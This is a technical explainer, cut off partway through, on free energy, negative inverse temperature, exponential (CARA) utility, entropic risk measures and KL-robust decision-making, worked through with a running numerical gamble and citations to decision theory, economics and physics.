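# Negative inverse temperature, risk sensitivity and KL-robust decision-making

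## What are free energy, inverse temperature and relative entropy?

Risk-sensitive and robust decision-making are two forms of caution under uncertainty. A risk-averse agent knows the odds but values a gamble at less than its average payoff because the result could be bad. A robust agent distrusts the odds and looks for actions that still turn out tolerably if its model is somewhat wrong. One formula, the free energy, covers a large part of the mathematics of both. It has a single adjustable number, the inverse temperature. The formula describes an agent choosing its own actions with limited resources when this number is positive, and a cautious agent when it is negative.

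### Utility and a gamble

A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome x, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U weighted by the probability of each outcome. E_P[U] denotes this average under a probability distribution P.

One small decision problem illustrates most of what follows. An agent chooses between a sure utility of 8 and a gamble that gives utility 10 with probability 0.9 and utility 0 with probability 0.1. The gamble's expected utility is 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an agent considers only a gamble's average utility. It would be indifferent between this gamble and one that gives utility 900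 with probability 0.01 and utility 0 otherwise, because both average 9. The payoffs are in utility, not money, so they already account for a second million usually being worth less than the first.

The gamble as stated involves risk: the outcome is unknown, but its probabilities are known. If 0.9 were only the agent's best guess, the agent would also face ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. (Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, draw a finer line, and separate doubt about how to weigh rival models from doubt about whether a given model is flawed in some unknown way.)

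### Relative entropy

The free energy compares two distributions. One is the reference distribution Q, which holds the probabilities the agent starts from. If x ranges over the agent's own actions, Q is its default policy, the mixture of actions it would take without further thought. If x ranges over events in the world, Q is the agent's best model of them. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) allows both readings of the same equations, and much of the later argument depends on which one applies.

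Relative entropy measures how far another distribution P has moved away from Q. Its other name, Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, comes from the statisticians who introduced it in 1951. The definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take the gamble, with Q = (0.9, 0.1), and suppose that the true odds are fifty-fifty, so P = (0.5, 0.5). Then

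KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

This relative entropy can be read as the average evidence from each play. If someone played the gamble ten times and the odds were fifty-fifty, the results would on average shift the log odds between the two hypotheses by 5.1 in favour of P, a factor of about 165 in the odds. A distortion of half a nat per play is therefore easy to detect with a little data. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* gives a much larger example, in which turning a 1% event into a 90% event corresponds to a relative entropy of about 3.82 nats.

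Relative entropy is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Swapping P and Q in the example above gives 0.368 nats instead of 0.511. Relative entropy is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out. This limits every method built on relative entropy, because any P at a finite relative entropy from Q must also give that outcome probability zero.

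### The free energy

With these pieces in place, the free energy of a distribution P is

F[P] = E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖Q).

The first term is the expected utility under P. The second is a penalty for departing from Q, equal to 1/β units of utility per nat of relative entropy. For positive β, the agent looks for the P with the highest free energy.

β sets the penalty on each nat of relative entropy. When β is large, the penalty is almost zero, so the agent can move P to wherever utility is highest. When β is small and positive, the penalty is so large that even a sizeable gain in utility may not outweigh it, and the agent stays close to its default.

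The best distribution has a simple form:

P*(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(βU(x)).

The agent multiplies each reference probability by exp(βU) and then divides by Z so that the results add up to one. This operation is exponential tilting. It leaves the shape of Q recognisable: the odds between any two outcomes are their odds under Q, multiplied by the exponential of β times the difference in utility. To see that P* is the maximiser, solve its formula for U and substitute the result into the free energy. After some cancellation,

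F[P] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P‖P*).

Only the last term depends on P, and it is zero exactly when P = P*. The highest free energy is therefore (1/β) log Z, which equals (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βU)]. This is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the uncertain situation.

Suppose the agent must choose between the gamble, worth 9 on average, and the sure 8, and that by default it chooses by tossing a fair coin. The reference distribution over the two actions is then (0.5, 0.5), and the formulas give the following.

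| β | Price of one nat | Probability of taking the gamble | Relative entropy from the coin toss | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 8.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 8.62 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 8.86 |

At β = 0.1 the agent does barely better than the coin toss, while at β = 5 it takes the better option more than 99% of the time. The free energy approaches 8.5, the coin toss's average, as β shrinks to zero, and 9, the value of the best action, as β grows without limit. In the second limit the agent becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

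The size of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the utilities. In the formula for P*, β appears only multiplied by U, so doubling every utility has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling β. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged and raises the certainty equivalent by that constant.

### Why this price, and why these names

Ortega and colleagues use a model of search to explain why the penalty for departing from Q is relative entropy rather than some other measure. An agent draws options at random from a reference set until one lands in a target set. If each draw has probability p of success, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. They assume that the search penalty depends continuously on p alone, that it rises as the target gets rarer, and that the penalty for narrowing the options in two stages is the sum of the penalties for each stage.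 Only functions of the form −(1/β) log p, with β positive, meet these conditions. The penalty is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and applying it to a whole distribution of choices gives the relative entropy in the free energy.

The same paper gives a procedure that produces P* without computing Z. The agent draws an option from Q and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the coin-toss example, it always accepts the gamble. With β = 1, it accepts the sure 8 about 37% of the time. The procedure then takes about 1.5 draws on average and reproduces the 0.731 in the table. With β = 5, the agent accepts the sure 8 less than 1% of the time and needs about two draws on average. A higher β makes the agent more selective, so it needs more draws. This is a version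 of the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s idea of "satisficing", settling for an option that is good enough.

The vocabulary comes from physics. Ortega and Braun illustrate it with a single gas molecule in a box at temperature T. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the volume takes −kT log p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and removes −log p nats of uncertainty about its position. The work per nat is therefore proportional to the temperature, which makes β an inverse temperature. In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. Ortega and colleagues note that the decision-theoretic usage differs slightly, because utilities correspond to negative energies and what decision theorists call the free energy is a difference between two free energies with the sign reversed.

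The formulas for P* and the certainty equivalent hold whether or not one accepts the interpretation in terms of limited resources, which is more open to doubt. That interpretation assumes that a single number can represent every limit on deliberation, whether of time, memory or effort. Ortega and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they concede that the exact relation between their information cost and a program's running time or memory use is unknown.

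### Where the mathematics comes from

The exponential of utility entered this field through stochastic control, the theory of controlling systems subject to random disturbance. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published on risk-sensitive decision processes in 1972, and David Jacobson applied an exponential criterion to linear systems in 1973. Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*. From the 1990s the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied these tools to the problem of model error. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, the decision-maker fears that the data come from a perturbed version of its model, and relative entropy limits how large a perturbation it considers. The free-energy theory of bounded rationality, meaning rationality with limited resources, came later.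 Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, built it from axioms about choice and found that the risk-sensitive and worst-case rules of control theory were special cases.

### Notation

Four letters carry most of the later argument:

- β is the inverse temperature, and it can have either sign.
- λ is the risk-aversion coefficient, equal to −β when β is negative. A larger λ means more pessimism.
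- θ = 1/λ is the penalty price: the utility that one nat of distortion costs an imagined adversary who bends the agent's model against it. An agent with β = −0.5 has λ = 0.5 and θ = 2.
- δ is the radius of a KL ball, the set of all distributions P with KL(P‖Q) at most δ. For the gamble, the fifty-fifty distribution lies inside a ball of radius 0.6 and outside one of radius 0.5.

The same letter can have opposite meanings in the original papers, so it helps to check each paper's symbols first. Ortega and colleagues write α for the inverse temperature. Four years earlier, Ortega and Braun used α for the temperature itself, so perfect rationality corresponds to infinite α in the later paper and zero α in the earlier one. QuantEcon follows Hansen and Sargent, with θ as defined above and η in place of δ. Their θ is always positive, and caution grows as it falls towards zero. Whittle measures risk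 aversion by −θ, so a cautious controller has a negative θ.

Control theorists also tend to minimise a cost C where economists maximise a utility U. In Stanford's lecture slides *Linear exponential quadratic regulator*, the controller minimises (1/γ) log E[exp(γC)], with γ positive for an agent that dislikes risk. Setting U = −C and γ = λ turns this into the negative of the certainty equivalent given earlier, so minimising one is the same as maximising the other. In multi-step planning, γ also denotes the discount factor for future rewards.

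## What does the objective mean when the inverse temperature is negative?

The coin-toss example used only positive β. When β is negative, the formulas for P* and the certainty equivalent still give definite numbers, but P* solves a different problem.

### From a maximum to a minimum

Expected utility is linear in P, while relative entropy is convex, so its graph curves upwards. For positive β, the free energy subtracts a positive multiple of the relative entropy, so it curves downwards and has one maximum. For negative β, the factor −1/β is positive, so the free energy adds a multiple of the relative entropy and has one minimum.

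In the gamble, let p be the probability of the bad outcome, which has utility 0, under P. The second derivative of the free energy with respect to p is −1/(βp(1 − p)), which has the opposite sign to β. At β = −0.5, the free energy is 9 when p = 0.1, where P equals Q. It falls to a minimum of 4.49 at p = 0.943, then rises to 4.61 at p = 1.

In general, the identity F[P] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P‖P*) holds for either sign of β. When β is negative, the last term is positive except at P = P*, where it is zero, so P* minimises F. Ortega and colleagues therefore let the sign of the inverse temperature determine whether to maximise or minimise. Maximising at negative β would make little sense, because the penalty for leaving Q becomes a bonus. For example, at β = −0.5 and p = 0 the free energy is 10.21, which is more than the gamble's largest payoff.

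Whether β is positive or negative, P* has the smallest relative entropy from Q among all distributions with the same expected utility as P*. That expected utility is higher than Q's when β is positive and lower when β is negative.

### The value as β changes

The value of the optimum is (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βU)] in both cases. For the gamble it comes out as follows.

| β | Probability of the bad outcome under P* | Expected utility under P* | Relative entropy from Q | Value |
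|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 9.99 | 0.101 | 9.79 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 0.232 | 7.68 | 0.073 | 8.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.943 | 0.57 | 1.958 | 4.49 |
| −1 | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 2.298 | 2.30 |

The value approaches 10, the highest utility among outcomes that Q allows, as β goes to +∞, and 0, the lowest, as β goes to −∞. The formula is undefined at β = 0, but the value approaches the ordinary mean as β approaches 0 from either side. An agent choosing between the gamble and a sure 8 would take the gamble if β were above about −0.15.

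The value never falls as β rises. To prove this, call the value V(β) and differentiate it. The derivative of log Z is the expected utility under P*, so

V′(β) = (1/β) E_P*[U] − (1/β²) log Z = (1/β²) (β E_P*[U] − log Z).

The bracket on the right is exactly KL(P*‖Q), an identity that *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives in an appendix. Therefore

V′(β) = KL(P*‖Q)/β².

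Relative entropy is never negative, so neither is the slope. The slope is zero only if every outcome that Q allows has the same utility. The same appendix shows that the derivative of KL(P*‖Q) with respect to β is β times the variance of utility under P*. So P* moves further from Q as β moves away from zero in either direction.

Near β = 0 the slope is half the variance of U under Q, which gives the approximation V ≈ E_Q[U] + (β/2) Var_Q[U]. A negative β therefore penalises variability. (Ortega and Braun printed this expansion with a minus sign in 2011, which must be a slip, since their text explains that a negative parameter penalises variability.) The gamble has variance 9, so the approximation gives 8.55 at β = −0.1, where the true value is 8.41. It is much less accurate at β = −0.5, where it gives 6.75 and the true value is 4.49.

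### Whose distribution is P?

The calculation so far does not specify who or what chooses P. Suppose first that x ranges over the agent's own actions. In the coin-toss example, β = −5 makes the agent take the sure 8, the worse option, more than 99% of the time. In the limiting case, which Ortega and Braun call "anti-rational", the agent always selects the action with the worst outcome, so it is not cautious in any useful sense.

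When x ranges over events in the world, P* is a distorted version of the agent's model that gives more weight to bad outcomes. At β = −0.1, the agent evaluates the gamble as if the chance of getting nothing were 23%, not 10%. Ortega and Braun describe the limit of very negative β as an extremely pessimistic observer who anticipates only the worst. The agent can still pick the best action under this pessimistic model, provided that its choice has a separate, positive inverse temperature. This is the combination that matters for risk aversion and robustness.

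When β is negative, the acceptance test in the sampling procedure for P* has to compare each draw with the lowest utility instead of the highest. For the gamble at β = −0.5, the procedure accepts every 0 and fewer than 1% of the 10s, so it needs about 9.4 draws on average to accept one. This is a search for something bad to do if the draws are actions, but if they are events, it is a search through the agent's own model for a bad scenario to prepare for.

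*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) suggests a related interpretation, in which a positive β measures how many samples someone draws before keeping the best, and a negative β how many before keeping the worst. The supporting theorem is weak. It bounds the gap between the tilted distribution and the distribution of the best of β samples, but both concentrate on the best outcome as β grows, and the theorem allows the samples to come from almost any distribution. In the gamble, keeping the worst of about 2.5 draws from Q would match β = −0.1, while matching β = −0.5 would take about 27. So the number of draws increases as β becomes more negative, but not in proportion to it.

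### Friendly, indifferent and adversarial environments

Ortega and Braun's 2011 axioms allow β to have either sign. They lead to a logarithm much as the search argument does, with the utility gain from an event equal to 1/β times the logarithm of its probability. β is positive for a decision-maker, who gives more probability to events of higher utility, and negative for an adversarial opponent, who gives them less. On this reading, the environment, meaning whoever controls x, works for the agent's utility when β is positive, works against it when β is negative, and is indifferent to it when β is zero. The size of β sets how far the environment can depart from its default behaviour Q.

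In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) based an experiment on this reading, using a simulated two-armed bandit (a slot machine with two levers). In each round, the bandit placed a reward of 1 behind one arm, and the player won it by pulling that arm. By default, the bandit placed the reward behind the first arm 40% of the time and the second 60%. Four versions of the bandit had β equal to 1, 0, −1 and −2. One player chose each of 1,000 pulls by flipping a fair coin. Another pulled the first arm 500 times and then the second 500 times.

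Each bandit reacted to the player's strategy (the probability of choosing each arm), not to single pulls. The coin-flipper gets an average of 0.5 from both hiding places, so the tilt has no effect and the average reward is about 0.5 with all four bandits. For the predictable player, the formula for P* gives average rewards of about 0.72 with the friendly bandit, 0.50 with the indifferent one, and 0.28 and 0.13 with the two adversarial ones. Both players pull each arm about equally often, so these differences come entirely from how the bandits can exploit or reward predictability.

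Few environments can observe an agent's strategy. Ortega and Legg also allow a weaker interpretation, in which the agent attributes hostility to an environment it does not know well. For instance, an agent that learned in a simulator could assume that reality is less favourable than the simulation. A negative β then describes how the agent plans, and the environment need not be hostile.

The word "adversary" can also apply when β is positive. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) showed that an agent maximising free energy over its own actions at positive β behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary opponent. This opponent subtracts a cost C(x) from the utility of each action and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with C(x). Its best strategy is to subtract most from the actions whose probability the agent has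 raised furthest above the default, so that every action has the same utility after costs. This opponent changes the payoffs, whereas the adversary at negative β changes the probabilities of events.

### Why choice probabilities and value do not reveal the sign

An observer might hope to read the sign of β from behaviour. An equivalence result by Ortega and colleagues shows that this requires knowing the utilities. Let C be the certainty equivalent of a problem with utilities U and inverse temperature β. For any other non-zero value β′, define new utilities

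U′(x) = C + (β/β′)(U(x) − C).

The new problem has the same reference distribution, the same P* and the same certainty equivalent, because β′(U′ − C) equals β(U − C) for every outcome and so the relative exponential weights don't change. The change stretches or shrinks the utilities around C, and also flips them around C if β′ has the opposite sign to β.

In the gamble at β = −0.5, C is 4.49. Switching to β′ = +0.5 reflects each utility about C, so the 10 becomes −1.03 and the 0 becomes 8.97. The probability of the second outcome still rises from 10% to 94%, and the value is still 4.49. You therefore can't tell from Q, P* and the value alone whether an adversary is pushing the agent towards a bad outcome, as in the first version, or a friend is pushing it towards a good one, as in the second.

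The result extends to problems with several steps, and Ortega and colleagues draw an odd conclusion from it. A minimax problem, in which the agent guards against an adversary, is equivalent to one in which an anti-rational, risk-seeking agent picks a harmful action "in the hope that the environment will save it". In a simple version from the running example, a fully rational agent facing an environment with β = −0.5 values the gamble at 4.49 and chooses the sure 8. If we subtract every utility from 16 and reverse the signs of both inverse temperatures, the sure option is still worth 8, while the gamble pays 6 or 16. The environment is now friendly and makes the 16 more likely, so the gamble is worth 11.51. The anti-rational agent wants the lowest value, so it again picks the sure 8.

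This equivalence limits what certain data can show, but caution and self-sabotage are still different, because the two descriptions differ on which outcomes are good. An observer who knows Q and P*, and also knows that 10 is better than 0, can tell the sign of β from the direction in which probability moved. If the observer also knows the size of the utility difference, the change in the log odds gives β itself. The equivalence does not cover β = 0, where P* equals Q whatever the utilities are.

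If the environment actually reacts to the agent, the agent can experiment. Ortega and Legg propose treating both β and the environment's default behaviour as unknowns, and estimating them from how the environment responds to different strategies. This requires a further assumption, for example that the environment's attitude stays the same over time. They also describe a simpler test of whether the environment's response still depends on the agent's strategy, given the action the agent took. A positive result would show that the environment has information about the strategy, but not whether it uses that information for or against the agent.

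### Negative temperature in physics

Physics has negative temperatures too. In thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), so energy corresponds to negative utility. When T is negative, high-energy states are more probable than low-energy ones, the reverse of the positive case. *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom* (Braun, Ronzheimer and colleagues, 2012; a different Braun) explains that energy must then have an upper limit, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Ordinary moving particles have no such limit, but the experimenters created one for about 110,000 potassium atoms in a lattice of laser light, partly by switching the forces between the atoms from repulsion to attraction. The atoms then gathered at the highest kinetic energies the lattice allowed.

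β is a better scale than temperature in both subjects. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, point out that β passes smoothly through zero while the temperature jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. In the decision problem, 1/β, the price of a nat, makes the same jump. Nothing dramatic happens to the agent there, because a huge price of either sign keeps P* close to Q. Reversing the signs of utility and β together also has a physical counterpart. *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014) shows that turning a system's energies upside down changes its temperature from T to −T.

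Physicists disagree about whether these states have a negative temperature. *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013) uses a different definition of entropy, under which absolute temperature stays positive, while Baldovin and colleagues defend the usual definition. The dispute doesn't affect decision-making, where β is only a parameter in the objective.

The condition on utility is milder than the one on energy. A negative β gives exponentially growing weight to bad outcomes, but utility can still be unbounded below if very bad outcomes are rare enough under Q for E_Q[exp(βU)] to be finite. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) defines tilting only on an interval of parameter values where this average is finite. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, the value at β = −0.25 is −2.77, compared with an average utility of −2. At β = −0.5 and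 below, the value is minus infinity. If the probability of a large loss shrinks only as a power of its size, the value is minus infinity at every negative β.

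## Why does the negative-temperature value belong to an agent with exponential utility?

When β is negative, (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βU)] is what economists call the certainty equivalent of an expected-utility agent with an exponential utility function. This agent trusts its model and imagines no adversary, so its caution comes entirely from the shape of its utility function.

### The derivation

Suppose for now that the payoffs x are amounts of money, so the running gamble pays $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The agent's utility for money is

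u(x) = 1 − exp(−λx), with λ > 0.

This curve rises steeply and then flattens towards 1. At λ = 0.5, the first $5 add 0.918 to the agent's utility and the next $5 add only 0.075.

The certainty equivalent c is the sure amount that gives the same utility as the gamble. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, favour this way of describing preferences because it puts utility into units of payoff, so that the cost of risk is simply the gap between c and the average payoff. Here c must satisfy

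1 − exp(−λc) = 1 − E_Q[exp(−λx)],

and taking logarithms gives

c = −(1/λ) log E_Q[exp(−λx)].

Substituting β = −λ turns this into the free-energy value, (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βx)]. At λ = 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.894. A sure $4.49 has the same utility, and $4.49 is also the value found earlier for β = −0.5.

The agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $8 when exp(−8λ) = 0.1 + 0.9 exp(−10λ), which gives the earlier threshold of λ ≈ 0.151. Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed the reciprocal of this critical coefficient as an index of riskiness. For the decision to give up $8 and play the gamble, the index is about $6.60. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues explain in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) that fewer exponential-utility agents accept a gamble with a higher index.

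### Mean, variance and higher cumulants

Expanding the logarithm in powers of λ gives

c = κ₁ − (λ/2)κ₂ + (λ²/6)κ₃ − (λ³/24)κ₄ + …

The coefficients κ are the cumulants of the payoff. κ₁ is the mean and κ₂ is the variance. κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the rare outcomes are bad, and κ₄ is larger when extreme outcomes are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance.

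For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero, so c is exactly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. For other distributions the two-term formula can be poor, as it was for the running gamble at λ = 0.5. Adding terms does not help there. Three terms give 3.75 and four give 1.59, and the series for this gamble converges only if λ is below about 0.38. At λ = 0.1, three terms give 8.43, close to the true value of 8.41.

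The next table compares three gambles with mean 9 and variance 9, all at λ = 0.5.

| Gamble | κ₃ | Two-term value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 with probability 0.9, otherwise $0 | −72 | 6.75 | 4.49 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| $8 with probability 0.9, otherwise $18 | 72 | 6.75 | 8.21 |

The last gamble never pays less than $8, but an agent using the two-term formula would choose a sure $7 instead. The exponential agent never makes this mistake, because its utility always rises with money. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) shows that mean-variance rules do have other attractive properties, since they add up over independent risks and assign a lower value to a gamble when its spread increases but its mean doesn't change.

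### Constant absolute risk aversion

*Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (John Pratt, 1964, reprinted in 2013) measures an agent's dislike of risk at wealth w by the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w). Kenneth Arrow used the same measure a year later. The agent would pay about half the coefficient times the variance to avoid a small risk with mean zero.

For u(x) = 1 − exp(−λx), the coefficient −u″/u′ is λ at every level of wealth. Conversely, if the coefficient is a positive constant λ, integrating twice gives this function, up to a choice of zero and unit. Economists therefore call this family constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

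A CARA agent's initial wealth has no effect on which gambles it accepts. Adding w to every payoff raises every certainty equivalent by w, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Under most other utility functions, wealth does affect the choice. With logarithmic utility, for example, an agent that owns $1 prefers the sure $8 to the running gamble, while one that owns $10 prefers the gamble. Pratt thought it reasonable for wealth to have this effect, and Zeckhauser and Keeler report his view that many people would feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk as they grow richer. This counts against a constant coefficient as a model of human attitudes to money.

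CARA agents can also value independent gambles separately. The certainty equivalents of such gambles add up, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Two independent plays of the running gamble are worth $8.97 at λ = 0.5. The agent discounts each play for risk by the same amount, however many times it plays. It values 100 plays at $449 and would rather have a sure $450, although the chance that 100 plays pay less than $450 is below one in 10²⁷.

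This additivity nearly characterises the family. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a certainty equivalent for bounded gambles adds up over independent gambles and never falls when a gamble improves, it is a weighted average of the values (1/β) log E_Q[exp(βx)] at different β. The average can include the mean (β → 0) and the gamble's minimum (β → −∞) and maximum (β → +∞). An expected-utility agent must use a single β.

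The theorem applies to organisations in which several people make separate decisions. Suppose one employee has λ = 0.5 and a colleague is risk-neutral. The employee swaps the gamble from the running example for a sure $5, and the colleague gives up a sure $8.90 for an independent copy of the gamble. The firm now holds one gamble and $5, when it could have held one gamble and $8.90. Such losses can be ruled out in general only if everyone uses the same monotone, additive certainty equivalent.

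### The entropic risk measure

In finance, the negative of this certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure, (1/λ) log E_Q[exp(−λx)]. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, treat a risk measure as a capital requirement, the money that someone must add to a financial position to make it acceptable. (They define the entropic measure as a penalised worst case over alternative models and then derive the exponential formula.)

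A trader who gives up a sure $8 for the running gamble gains $2 with probability 0.9 and loses $8 with probability 0.1. The capital requirement is $3.51 at λ = 0.5. It is zero at λ = 0.151 and approaches the full $8 as λ grows. Value at Risk, the industry standard, depends only on whether the probability of a loss exceeds a threshold. With a 10% threshold, it would require no added capital for this position, even if the possible loss were $8,000.

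Adding a sure dollar to a position lowers the entropic capital requirement by exactly one dollar. Föllmer and Weber cite a 1931 result by Bruno de Finetti, which implies that only exponential and linear utility have certainty equivalents that yield capital requirements with this property.

The measure does not scale with the size of the position. Doubling the trader's stake raises the requirement from $3.51 to $11.40. It is therefore convex, meaning that it never penalises diversification, but it is not "coherent", a stricter standard under which doubling a position must double its risk. (*Monotone Additive Statistics* calls it coherent in passing, which is a slip.)

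Reinforcement learning researchers use the same measure. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) derive it from exponential utility and apply it at each step of a decision process. They note that the field has no standard sign convention for the parameter. Their β is positive for a risk-averse agent, so it corresponds to λ here.

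### What does x measure?

λ has a different meaning if the running gamble's payoffs are in utility, as they were originally. The standard utility function in economics, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is defined by an agent's choices between gambles. If it assigns 10, 9 and 0 to three outcomes, the agent is by definition indifferent between a sure 9 and a gamble with a 90% chance of the 10 and a 10% chance of the 0. An agent that values this gamble at 4.49 has a different von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, namely 1 − exp(−λU). U must then measure something else, such as how good each outcome is without risk, and λ expresses an additional attitude to risk.

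In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue for separating the two. They imagine an ideal second good, a "yardstick", that an agent can trade against money under certainty. The trades reveal a function f(m), the value of m dollars in units of the yardstick. They then assume that owning more of the yardstick never changes how the agent ranks monetary gambles. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, the agent's utility must then be g(f(m) + y), where y is the amount of the yardstick and g is either linear or exponential. As before, the exponential appears because adding a constant to its argument leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

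This construction also offers an answer to Pratt's point about wealth. If the value of money is f(m) = log m, the combined utility for money is 1 − m^(−λ), with absolute risk aversion (1 + λ)/m. The agent has a constant coefficient for value but becomes less averse to a given monetary risk as it grows richer. Someone who rejects the idea that money has a value apart from choices under risk will see an exponential of utility as just another utility function, and Alaoui and Penta acknowledge that such a reader can dismiss the construction.

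In either case the size of λ, like that of β, depends on the scale of x. Suppose a designer multiplies all rewards in the running gamble by 10 and leaves λ at 0.5. The gamble now pays 100 or 0, and its certainty equivalent is 4.61. That is 0.46 on the old scale, down from 4.49. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit, so a value of λ for them has no meaning until someone chooses a unit.

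### Small stakes and large stakes

The main objection to a constant λ is that no single value gives sensible choices at all stakes. This follows from a more general argument in Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), which covers any agent whose utility for wealth is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last.

Suppose such an agent rejects a fifty-fifty bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Gaining $110 must then add no more utility than losing $100 takes away. Because the agent's utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 100/110, or 91%, of a dollar at the bottom. If the agent would reject the bet at every level of wealth, these reductions compound, and once it is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as before. In one of Rabin's examples, which Mu and colleagues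 cite in their paper on background risk, an agent that rejects the bet at all wealth levels below $300,000 must, at wealth levels below $290,000, also reject an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

A CARA agent rejects the $100/$110 bet if λ is above about 0.00091 per dollar. At that value, losing $763 has a utility of −1, while no gain can have a utility above 1. The agent therefore turns down any fifty-fifty bet with a possible loss of $763 or more, however large the prize.

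A smaller λ moves the problem to small stakes. At λ = 0.000048 per dollar, the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $20,000, which seems reasonable. But it values the $100/$110 bet at $4.73, barely less than the bet's average payoff of $5, so it is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. Many people are more cautious with such sums. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71% rejected a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550.

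Economists disagree about how much this argument proves against expected utility. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that similar arguments apply to many rival theories. *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* argues that the argument either has no general force against expected utility or is a problem for every theory that applies a concave function to money. An expected-utility theorist can also deny that people reject the small bet at every level of wealth. This reply fails for a CARA agent, because its choices are the same at every level of wealth.

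Another response is that people judge a gamble in isolation from their other risks. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that the gamble's outcomes come to mind more easily than background wealth. For a CARA agent this shortcut is usually harmless, since an independent background risk lowers the value of accepting and of rejecting by the same amount. It fails when the background risk has heavy enough tails. Mu and colleagues calculate that if a person's wealth follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and its standard deviation is at least about $1,557, anyone who prefers more money to less is better off accepting the $100/$110 bet. With that background risk, a CARA agent averse enough to reject the bet in isolation assigns minus infinity to both options, so it can't use certainty equivalents to choose between them.

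The most practical defence of a constant λ is that it can be set for one range of stakes. *Monotone Additive Statistics* notes that indifference to wealth is a good approximation when stakes are small, and that it helps economists study insurance choices without knowing each household's wealth. A CARA agent judges gambles much smaller than 1/λ almost entirely by their average, and much larger ones almost entirely by their worst outcomes. This defence works if the range is known in advance and the stakes stay inside it. It also makes λ specific to a task, so a value inferred from an agent's small bets is a poor guide to how cautious it should be about large ones.

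## Why does exponential risk aversion amount to fear of a wrong model?

Suppose one agent has exponential utility with risk aversion λ and trusts its model completely, while another distrusts its model and imagines an adversary who shifts the probabilities against it. The two agents give every gamble the same value if the adversary incurs a penalty of 1/λ units of utility per nat of KL divergence from the model. The formula that connects them is named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, who developed it in the 1970s while studying the probabilities of rare events.

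### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

For any λ > 0,

−(1/λ) log E_Q[exp(−λU)] = min over P of { E_P[U] + (1/λ) KL(P‖Q) }.

The left side is the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility. The right side is the lowest total the adversary can reach by replacing Q with another distribution P, where the penalty for the replacement raises the total.

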